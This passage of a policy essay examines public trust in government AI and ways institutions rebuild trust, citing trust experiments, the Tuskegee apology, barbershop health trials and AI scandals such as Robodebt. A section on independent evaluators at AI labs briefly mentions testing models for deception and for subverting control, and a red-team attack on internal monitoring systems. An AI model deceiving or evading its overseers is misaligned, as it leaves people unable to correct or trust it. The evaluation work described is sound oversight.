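Reading about the benefits of AI raised trust by half a point, but people also felt slightly less in control. When they read about a risk as well, trust fell to about half a point below the level for human officials, and the feeling of lost control rose by more than a point. The share of people above the midpoint for lost control was 45.4% for human officials and 81.6% for the version about dependency. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

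Wuttke and colleagues describe a pattern they call "failure by success", in which a government introduces AI, wins trust because refunds arrive sooner, and expands its use until people notice that nobody can check or reverse the decisions.

The effect on trust was weaker for welfare, the area most relevant to people like Marta. Even with human officials, trust was lowest there, at 2.97. The paragraphs on dependency and contestability lowered it by only 0.24 and 0.20 points, and chance could explain both differences. The researchers describe their results as robust across all three areas. That is true of the loss of control that the risk paragraphs caused, but not of the effect on trust. Trust in welfare may have fallen less because the human office in the description was already slow, with waits of four to six weeks and sometimes several months.

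The added paragraphs described worse systems, so lower trust among their readers does not show that governments lose trust by being open about risks. In the tax example, officials approved most of the AI's decisions without review, the AI also handled the first round of objections, and a human clerk became involved only after a lawsuit. People who trust a government less after reading this are responding sensibly to what it does. The paragraphs also used strong wording, such as "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus".

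The experiment also can't show which risk matters most, because in a pre-test with 301 other people, all three risk paragraphs made participants doubt that they could challenge an unfair state decision. No version described an overseer who had checked the AI. Researchers could easily add a version that did and, if enough people from mistreated groups took part, test whether the overseer's approval restores trust among them as much as among everyone else.

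### Who appoints, pays and can silence the overseer

In 2026 the leading AI companies began to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Instead it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. It began with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that six METR employees have access comparable to that of Anthropic's staff, and that the company can't veto their conclusions.

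METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access to their models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic also supplies the METR team's equipment and workspace, and can require redactions of some sensitive findings.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

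A British House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report because the information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. An elected committee has a far better claim to act for the public than an evaluator invited by a company, but it may see less of the evidence.

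In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated, and adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

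METR reports on its website that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. This is evidence of competence and some willingness to criticise, but weaker evidence of what METR would do if a damaging conclusion put its access at risk.

OpenAI announced similar agreements with four organisations in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has headings for rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. It takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on any request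 for more access.

Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes. The public will learn what access Transluce requested and didn't get, but if an internal model behaves badly, Transluce may tell only OpenAI and the committee.

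Under a pilot programme, Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert attempts to control them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the organisation's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the four participating organisations credible but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

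The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission legal authority to supervise the developers of general-purpose models, so it does not need to be invited. These models can perform many tasks and include the ones behind chatbots. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for them. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

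| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the overseer | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | EU law; national governments nominate commissioners and the European Parliament votes on them |
| Who pays | Not Anthropic, which supplies workspace and equipment | Not OpenAI, which supplies workspace, devices and computing | The EU budget |
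| Who can keep findings from the public | Anthropic, through redactions | OpenAI, through redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models | The Commission, which has to protect trade secrets |
| Power to stop a model | None in the announced terms | None in the announced terms | Can order restriction or withdrawal |

Only the Commission makes binding decisions, so only it needs a right to make them. METR and Transluce provide evidence and have little influence over people who don't believe them, whereas the Commission can remove a dangerous model from the market even if half of Europe distrusts the Commission.

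None of these arrangements addresses what Marta or Halima is worried about. Testing whether a model deceives its developers doesn't show whether a housing office uses it in ways that leave Somali families waiting. If the evaluator would approve 95% of models whether or not they were unfair to Somali tenants, approval shouldn't change Halima's belief about unfairness, even if she trusts the evaluator completely. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models also don't cover most of these local uses, which are mainly a matter for national authorities.

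### What could make an overseer's approval more convincing

Greater independence is the most obvious remedy. A company that picks its own evaluator can replace a critical one with a friendlier one. A public body could instead assign evaluators to companies and pay them from a fund that all developers pay into. This would answer much of the criticism of METR's position, but not Marta's objection. She distrusts the city, and an inspector assigned by the government may look no more independent to her than one the city chose. Independence also doesn't make an evaluator competent. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, stressed expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

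An overseer that can stop a deployment can prevent harm directly, and using that power in public can also change what people think of its approvals. Suppose Marta gives a 10% chance to Erik's view of the inspector. The inspector would be expected to reject about half of all programs if Erik is right, but only about 8% if Marta's own view is right. Marta then learns that the inspector rejected five of the last ten programs. That record is about 450 times as likely if Erik is right, so Marta should now give his view a 98% chance. The inspector's next approval would then raise her estimate of the chance that a program is safe from 40% to about 75%.

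The calculation assumes that the ten programs were typical and that Marta believes the record. A city could make its inspector look strict by having the inspector reject programs the city never intended to use. Strictness also has a downside, because claimants wait longer for a good program if the inspector rejects it by mistake.

Seats for affected communities could help if their members notice dangers that others miss. Suppose the city adds two tenants to a panel that, in Marta's view, approves 90% of unsafe programs. If the tenants recognise and can block half of the unsafe programs the panel would otherwise approve, without blocking any more safe ones, the rate falls to 45%. Approval would then raise Marta's belief that a program is safe to 0.58 instead of 0.41. If the other members can always outvote the tenants, the rate stays at 90% and approval still raises her belief only to 0.41.

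The main objection to such seats is that they can offer consultation without power, which Sherry Arnstein, a policy analyst, called tokenism in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Her examples included seats on boards where the existing powerholders keep a majority. Token seats can do harm because they let the city claim that tenants approved the program. Even members with a veto may not represent everyone. A Somali shopkeeper on the panel might miss a fault that affects disabled tenants, and a tenant who spends two years working closely with officials may start to share their views. The city would at least have to let communities choose their own members, pay them for their time, and publish their objections.

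The right to contest a decision protects people even if they don't trust the inspector. If the program stops Marta's allowance, she needs the reason, a person who can reverse the decision, and her money while she waits. Her appeal has to be a real one, unlike those in the tax description, where the AI reviewed objections to its own decisions. Successful appeals would also give the inspector a record of the program's errors.

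But people can appeal only if they know something went wrong, and no patient could have noticed the bias in the hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Finding such bias requires an overseer who can compare groups using everybody's records.

### Oversight without trust

Oversight can be legitimate without being trusted. The court hearing Marta's case has a right to decide it no matter what she thinks of the judge, and an inspector who keeps a faulty program out of the rent office protects her even if she thinks all inspectors are corrupt. Oversight is meant to prevent harm as well as to reassure people, and the first premise of the argument about approval leaves out preventing harm. An overseer who aimed mainly to reassure the public might do the job worse by keeping quiet about alarming failures.

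Distrust can also improve oversight when it makes people demand evidence. When the Commons committee questioned Anthropic's redactions, the company had to admit publicly that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify.

But an overseer still needs some cooperation from the public. Inspectors often learn about faults from the people who suffer them. If Marta gets a letter about another woman's income and thinks the inspector will pass her complaint to the fraud team, she will probably throw the letter away. The inspector then sees no complaints about confused names and approves the program for another year. For the fault to come to light, Marta has to believe it is safe to complain, even if she doesn't believe the inspector's approvals.

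## Whether trust can be rebuilt

Marta's city needs her to report faults, so it has to give her some reason to think it will treat her better than before. Officials would probably call this rebuilding trust, a phrase that can refer to four different goals:

- people say they trust the institution;
- people use its services;
- the institution deserves trust;
- someone answers for past wrongs.

An institution can achieve any of these without the others. Suppose housing offices in four towns all use a repair program that makes Somali families wait longer than other tenants.

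Ashby's office runs a friendly advertising campaign. More Somali tenants tell pollsters they trust the program, but they keep phoning their councillor about leaks, and the waits stay the same. Brill's office closes its telephone line, so every tenant has to use the program. Corley's office replaces the program, and Somali families now wait no longer than anyone else. Nobody tells them, so they still expect to wait longer. Denby's office apologises, pays each family for the months without heating and dismisses the manager who ignored their complaints, but it keeps the same program.

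All four offices could announce progress. Halima would gain most from living in Corley, although Ashby would rank first in a survey of trust.

### Institutional courage

The psychologist Jennifer Freyd calls the antidote to institutional betrayal "institutional courage". *Institutional Betrayal and Institutional Courage* describes it as a commitment to seek the truth and act morally despite risk, unpleasantness and short-term cost. That definition is too vague to follow without examples, but *When Sexual Assault Victims Speak Out, Their Institutions Often Betray Them* (Freyd, 2018) gives ten steps, which she wrote with sexual violence in mind and thinks apply to most institutions. The table shows how Marta's city could follow some of them after its program confused people who share a name.

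| Freyd's step | What the city could do |
|---|---|
| Do more than the law requires | Test the program for confused names before any court orders it |
| Respond sensitively to people who report harm | Stop asking Marta to prove that she isn't hiding income |
| Be accountable and apologise | Admit in writing that the office knew about the fault for a year |
| Cherish whistleblowers | Promote the clerk who first reported the fault |
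| Run anonymous surveys | Ask claimants whether the office has wrongly stopped their payments, and how it responded |
| Be open about data and policy | Publish the number of wrongly stopped payments for each group of claimants |
| Commit resources | Pay for staff to do all of this |

Most of these steps would make the office more trustworthy or hold it accountable for what it did, and few are meant to persuade anyone.

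Freyd's example of a courageous institution is Oregon State University, which had mishandled a rape report by Brenda Tracy. More than a decade later, it publicly apologised and hired her as a consultant on handling sexual assault. The job gave her some influence over how the university treated others.

The evidence that such acts help is still thin. *Institutional courage buffers against institutional betrayal, protects employee health* (Smidt, Adams-Clark and Freyd, 2023) reports a survey of 317 US workers who had been sexually harassed at work. Nearly 55% reported at least one betrayal by their employer and 76% reported institutional courage, so at least three in ten reported both. For instance, a manager might listen kindly to a complaint before the company covers it up.

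Workers who reported more courage from their employer were more satisfied with their jobs, more committed to their employer and had fewer physical symptoms. The link between betrayal and bad outcomes also appeared weaker when employers showed courage. But the survey can't show that courage caused any of this, since people who already like their employer may remember its response more favourably.

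### Apologies and promises after a bad visit to the doctor

*Repair Following Healthcare Institutional Betrayal* (Richie, 2023) and *Addressing Healthcare Institutional Betrayal* (2026) report the same experiment on repair. In it, 198 students at a university in the southeastern United States imagined a bad experience seeing a doctor about headaches or stomach pain. Among other things, the staff played down their symptoms, failed to communicate with each other and made it hard to complain.

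The students were then randomly assigned to four groups. The first read that the doctor discussed what had happened, showed empathy and apologised. The second read that an administrator did the same. The third read that the organisation would make changes because of their experience, and the fourth, a control group, read about no repair. The table shows average scores afterwards, adjusted for the students' answers before the repair.

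| What participants read | Trust | Remaining sense of betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor apologises | 34.7 | 109.2 |
| Administrator apologises | 28.1 | 129.9 |
| Organisation promises changes | 35.6 | 108.9 |
| No repair | 27.0 | 145.3 |

The doctor's apology and the promised changes each raised trust by about eight points compared with no repair. The administrator's apology made people feel less betrayed, but its effect on trust was so small that chance could easily explain it. Richie's abstract nevertheless states that all three repairs raised trust.

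The administrator's apology may have done more good than the trust scores show, because the questionnaire was designed to measure trust in a physician. A student could have forgiven the clinic and still distrusted the doctor who dismissed her pain. On six direct questions about whether trust and the relationship had been repaired, the administrator's apology scored about 16 out of 30, compared with 10 for no attempt at repair, 19 for the doctor's apology and 20 for the promised changes.

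None of the repairs had a detectable effect on whether participants expected to avoid care, delay it or hide information from doctors (p = 0.26). With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Still, it is an example of people saying they trust an institution more without planning to use it more.

The apology worked about as well as the promise of change, which is worrying. *Addressing Healthcare Institutional Betrayal* points out that a doctor's apology is free and takes little time, but might not prevent the next betrayal. A clinic that cared only about trust scores could therefore train its doctors to apologise and change nothing else. The participants who read about changes also had no evidence of them beyond the clinic's word.

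The experiment probably makes repair look easier than it is. The students began with very positive expectations of health care, averaging 14.4 out of 16. They imagined one bad visit and answered the final questions in the same session. Marta has spent a year being treated as a suspect, and Halima's distrust comes from what happened to many families. *Addressing Healthcare Institutional Betrayal* suggests that changes to the organisation may matter more in cases like these, where betrayal is long-lasting or seems directed at a vulnerable group.

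### The apology for the Tuskegee study

President Clinton apologized for the Tuskegee study in May 1997, 25 years after the press exposed it. He said of the men in the study, "They were betrayed" (Clinton, 1997). He also announced a memorial at Tuskegee and two measures to make future research more trustworthy: better training in bioethics and more community involvement (EBSCO, *Official Apology Issued for Tuskegee Experiments*, 2022).

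*Awareness of the Tuskegee Syphilis Study and the US Presidential Apology* (Katz, Kegeles and colleagues, 2008) used a survey of 1,133 adults in four US cities to examine how knowing about the study and the apology influenced people's willingness to take part in medical research. Black respondents' odds of being willing to take part despite having heard about the apology were 2.3 times those of white respondents (confidence interval 1.4 to 3.9). Their odds of being willing despite having heard about the Tuskegee study itself were 2.9 times those of white respondents (1.4 to 6.2).

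These figures don't show that the apology worked, because they compare Black people with white people, not people who had heard the apology with similar people who hadn't. The survey also has no figures from before the apology, since it took place between March 1999 and November 2000, according to KFF Health News' *Blacks Willing To Participate in Medical Research Despite Awareness of Tuskegee Study*.

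People can also be willing to join a study without trusting the researchers. Katz and colleagues suggest that Black respondents were used to facing increased risks in many activities, while the news shocked white respondents more. If so, some Black respondents may have been willing to take part even though they expected little from researchers.

Alsan and Wanamaker's evidence that Black men near Tuskegee were more mistrustful comes from a 1998 survey, a year after the apology. If the Tuskegee study caused the difference, the apology evidently hadn't removed it. But nobody knows whether the difference would have been larger without the apology.

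### Doctors who share their patients' race

Alsan and colleagues measured the use of services in their Oakland experiment. They recruited 1,374 men, mostly in barbershops, and offered them a free health screening and $50 for attending. Of these men, 637 completed the study at a temporary clinic staffed by six Black and eight non-Black doctors.

After talking to their doctor, men with a Black doctor were 18 percentage points more likely to take up preventive services than men with a non-Black doctor. The effect was larger for blood tests, at 20 points for diabetes and 26 points for cholesterol. Non-Black doctors persuaded some men to have their blood pressure or weight checked, but did not persuade men to have the blood tests.

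This difference did not appear in the men's ratings. They rated the experience about 4.8 out of 5 on average, whichever doctor they met, and 99% would have recommended their doctor. A hospital that looked only at patient satisfaction would have concluded that the doctor's race made no difference.

Fifty men said beforehand that they did "not at all" trust doctors to make decisions for them. After meeting a Black doctor, they were 14 percentage points more likely to get blood tests or a flu shot than men who trusted doctors completely. This suggests that the right doctor can reach people with strong mistrust, but the estimate is rough, and the similar pattern across the whole mistrust scale could be due to chance.

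People can use a service more without trusting it more. Before the men met their doctors, a $10 payment raised the share who chose a flu shot by 30 percentage points, and it's very unlikely that the money made anyone trust the clinic more. Alsan and colleagues think the Black doctors succeeded mainly because they communicated better. For example, men talked to them more about other health problems, although this estimate is imprecise.

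Hospitals can't copy this approach quickly, because Black men make up about 12% of American men but only 3% of male doctors. Hiring more Black male doctors also wouldn't fix a hospital's other failings unless those doctors had the power to correct them. Similarly, the housing office could hire a Somali caseworker to explain the repair program's decisions, but if she couldn't change an unfair decision, the office would be using her reputation to protect its program.

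### Treatment in barbershops

A trial in Los Angeles brought blood-pressure treatment to barbershops, where Black men already felt comfortable. Victor, Lynch and colleagues (2018), in *A Cluster-Randomized Trial of Blood-Pressure Reduction in Black Barbershops*, enrolled 319 Black men with high blood pressure from 52 shops. Barbers in some shops encouraged the men to meet a pharmacist there who could prescribe medication, while barbers in the others encouraged them to see a doctor and live more healthily.

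| After six months | Pharmacist in the shop | Advice to see a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in systolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | 27.0 | 9.3 |
| Reached a pressure below 130/80 | 63.6% | 11.7% |
| Took blood pressure medication | 100% | 63% |
| Doctor visits in the last three months | 1.2 | 1.1 |

After adjustment for differences between the groups, the pharmacists lowered systolic blood pressure by 21.6 mm Hg more than the advice did (confidence interval 14.7 to 28.4). This is a very large health improvement, but trust was not one of the trial's stated outcomes. The men also didn't see doctors more often, so there is little sign that the programme brought them back to ordinary health care.

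Barbers encouraged treatment in both groups, so the trial shows what the pharmacists added but can't show how much the barbers contributed, although people often describe it as evidence for trusted messengers. In an earlier trial, barbers measured blood pressure and referred men to doctors, which lowered systolic pressure by only 2.5 mm Hg more than handing out pamphlets did. A trusted messenger seems to achieve little if he sends people to a service that doesn't help them much.

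For *A qualitative analysis of post-hoc interviews with multilevel participants* (2024), Kohrman, Rashid and colleagues interviewed 20 of the men who had met a pharmacist. Eleven expressed scepticism about the medical establishment without being asked, but 16 valued their relationship with the pharmacist. The pharmacists met each man about seven times in six months, and seeing their blood pressure fall encouraged many of them. The men could take the medication and benefit from it while still distrusting medicine in general.

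Convenience is another explanation for the programme's success. Nineteen of the 20 men mentioned convenience and comfort as major reasons for taking part. Each man in the pharmacist group also received $25 per visit towards drugs and travel.

Kohrman and colleagues give much of the credit to community partnership, because barbers and patrons helped design the programme. This is plausible, since barbers would know how to raise the subject without annoying a customer. But the trial didn't compare the programme with one designed by researchers alone, so we can't tell from it how much the partnership helped.

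The programme hasn't spread widely, despite an estimated cost of only $17,162 for each additional year of healthy life. Kohrman and colleagues say that unstable funding and limited organisational capacity often hold such programmes back. An institution that works closely with a community for two years and then leaves when a grant runs out could easily give people a new reason for distrust.

### What followed the AI scandals

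Governments and police have responded to AI scandals mostly with money, apologies and new rules. The Dutch government promised €30,000 to every parent wronged in the childcare benefits scandal. Parents who had lost more could ask for an individual assessment, but many waited years for one. Prime Minister Mark Rutte apologised, and his government resigned in January 2021, but he also led the next government.

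The Australian government agreed in 2020 to refund the Robodebt payments. A settlement then added A$112 million in compensation, less than A$300 for each of the 381,000 people who had paid, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised in 2020 for any hurt the scheme had caused, but the royal commission did not report on the early legal warnings until 2023. An apology made before the facts are known can't cover what people learn later, so victims may reasonably want a second one.

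The Detroit case led to the most specific change in how officials may use facial recognition. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, the city paid $300,000 and agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition match, or put anyone in a photo line-up without other evidence linking that person to the crime. Police must also review cases since 2017 in which the technology helped them get an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement, so Detroit residents don't have to rely on the police department's promise to follow it.

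These measures partly redress past wrongs, and the Detroit rules should also prevent some future ones, but they may not have rebuilt trust. A parent may accept €30,000 because she needs the money and still never want to deal with the tax authority again. Researchers could use the long Dutch queue to study this by asking parents who had received their full compensation, and similar parents who were still waiting, whether they trusted the authority and whether they had claimed benefits they were entitled to.

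People may also receive money and an apology without learning what happened. The Dutch program showed officials risk scores without the reasons for them, so the authority could compensate a parent and still be unable to explain why it had suspected her. She might then worry that it would happen again.

Organizations often promise human review after an AI failure. This promise reassured participants in Longoni and colleagues' experiments, but most of them came from the general public rather than from communities that an office had mistreated. Someone wrongly accused by both a program and a caseworker may find it less reassuring.

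A version of Richie's experiment could test this with people whose benefits were wrongly stopped. Some would receive an apology from a caseworker, some an explanation of the fault, some a guarantee of human review and some nothing. Researchers could then check who applied for benefits over the next year, instead of only asking what people planned to do.

### Whether institutions should aim for trust

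Yolonda Wilson's doubts about trust as a remedy in health care suggest an argument against trying to rebuild it at all:

1. Institutions can raise trust without becoming more trustworthy.
2. This is often cheaper than real improvement.
3. An institution that aims for trust will therefore be tempted to stop at persuasion.
4. People who trust an untrustworthy institution are easier to harm.
5. Institutions should therefore aim to deserve trust and to answer for past wrongs, whether or not people trust them afterwards.

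Richie's experiment supports the first two premises, since an apology raised trust about as much as a promise to change the organisation. Tuskegee supports the fourth, because the men's trust kept them in a study that withheld treatment. The third is less certain, because a hospital that publicly commits to winning patients' trust may also give its internal critics an argument for real reforms.

The main reply is that people don't use useful services they don't trust. Corley's office has a fair program, but Somali families who don't know this may still not report leaks until their ceilings collapse, and making the program fairer wouldn't help them.

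This is a serious harm, but institutions can sometimes avoid it without rebuilding trust, by changing a service so that people need less trust to benefit from it. The barbershop programme did this for men who were sceptical of medicine. A city could do it for the heating grant by using the income records it already holds to find eligible residents and pay them automatically. Sagal would then get the grant without applying to a programme she distrusts. Record-matching similar to what Robodebt used to demand money from people could just as well be used to find people to whom the government owes money.

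Some services depend on what people choose to tell them. A midwife needs her patient to tell her about drinking during pregnancy, and an inspector needs people to complain. Institutions that provide these services have good reason to care whether people trust them, but they shouldn't gain that trust by misleading people.

One way to tell the difference is to ask whether a measure would also raise trust in an institution that hadn't improved. A warm apology might, but publishing how long Somali families wait would not, because the figures would increase distrust if those families still waited longer than everyone else. Corley's office should publish its waiting times for this reason, and Ashby's office probably won't want to.

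### Conditions for repair

Repair can hardly begin while the harm continues. If Somali families still wait longer, each new wait confirms what Halima already believes, and she would be wrong to change her mind. The institution also has to admit exactly what it did wrong. If the office says only that "mistakes were made", Marta can't tell whether it now understands that its program confuses names.

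Compensation should reach people without requiring them to trust the institution first. Denby's office could send payments to everyone in its records who waited too long. If it made families fill in a long form through the repair program, those who distrusted the office most would be the least likely to get anything.

Paying victims doesn't directly help people who only heard about the harm. Halima never asked for a repair, so she isn't owed money for a late one. She needs evidence about how the office treats Somali families as a group, such as independently checked waiting times. She may also learn from neighbours whose kitchens the office now repairs on time.

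People who stay away from an institution never see it improve. They are more likely to find out that it has improved if they can test it at little risk. The men in the barbershops could watch their blood pressure fall from one visit to the next. A benefits office could let claimants see a provisional decision, correct errors and withdraw without penalty before the decision counts. Sagal might try such a program even if she thought it would probably treat her unfairly.

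Repair also has to last after the people who began it leave. A claimant who trusts a kind caseworker may, once that caseworker leaves, be no more willing to deal with the office than she was before they met. Written rights, a budget and rules that a court can enforce last longer, but they don't replace a person who listens.

### Replacing or updating the system

An office can replace a program much faster than a hospital can replace its doctors. Whether this helps rebuild trust depends on what people think went wrong. Suppose the city buys a new program for the heating grant. Sagal thinks there is a 60% chance that the old software caused the unfair decisions and a 40% chance that the office did, by setting harsh rules or ignoring errors. If the software was at fault, she expects the new program to treat 80% of people like her fairly. If the office was at fault, she expects it to treat only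 20% of them fairly. As before, applying takes effort that she values at half the grant, so she applies if she thinks her chance of fair treatment is above 50%.

| What Sagal learns | Chance that the office was at fault | Chance of fair treatment | Does she apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a new program | 40% | 56% | Yes |
| The city explains the old fault and publishes tests of the new program | 10% | 74% | Yes |
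| A newspaper finds that the city replaced the program secretly | 57% | 46% | No |

The second row assumes that Sagal thinks such openness is six times as likely if the software was at fault as if the office was. The third assumes that she thinks secrecy is twice as likely if the office was at fault. The new program is the same in every row, but secrecy makes her less willing to use it. If she had been 90% sure from the start that the office was to blame, hearing only that the program had been replaced would have left her estimate of her chance of fair treatment at only 26%.

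Replacement therefore helps most when the fault was in the software, someone has identified it, and people can see that the new version doesn't share it. It is likely to renew suspicion when the office gives the same program a new name, or blames the software for something the office's managers decided. New software wouldn't end Dora's distrust, because she distrusts her hospital's staff.

Frequent updates make it harder for people to judge an AI system from experience. If Halima asks to see a year of equal waiting times, the office could replace the model twice in that time. The earlier waiting times would still be evidence about the office, which chose and checked every version, but weaker evidence about the current model. Before each change, the office could run the old and new versions on the same repair requests and publish how the results differ for Somali families.
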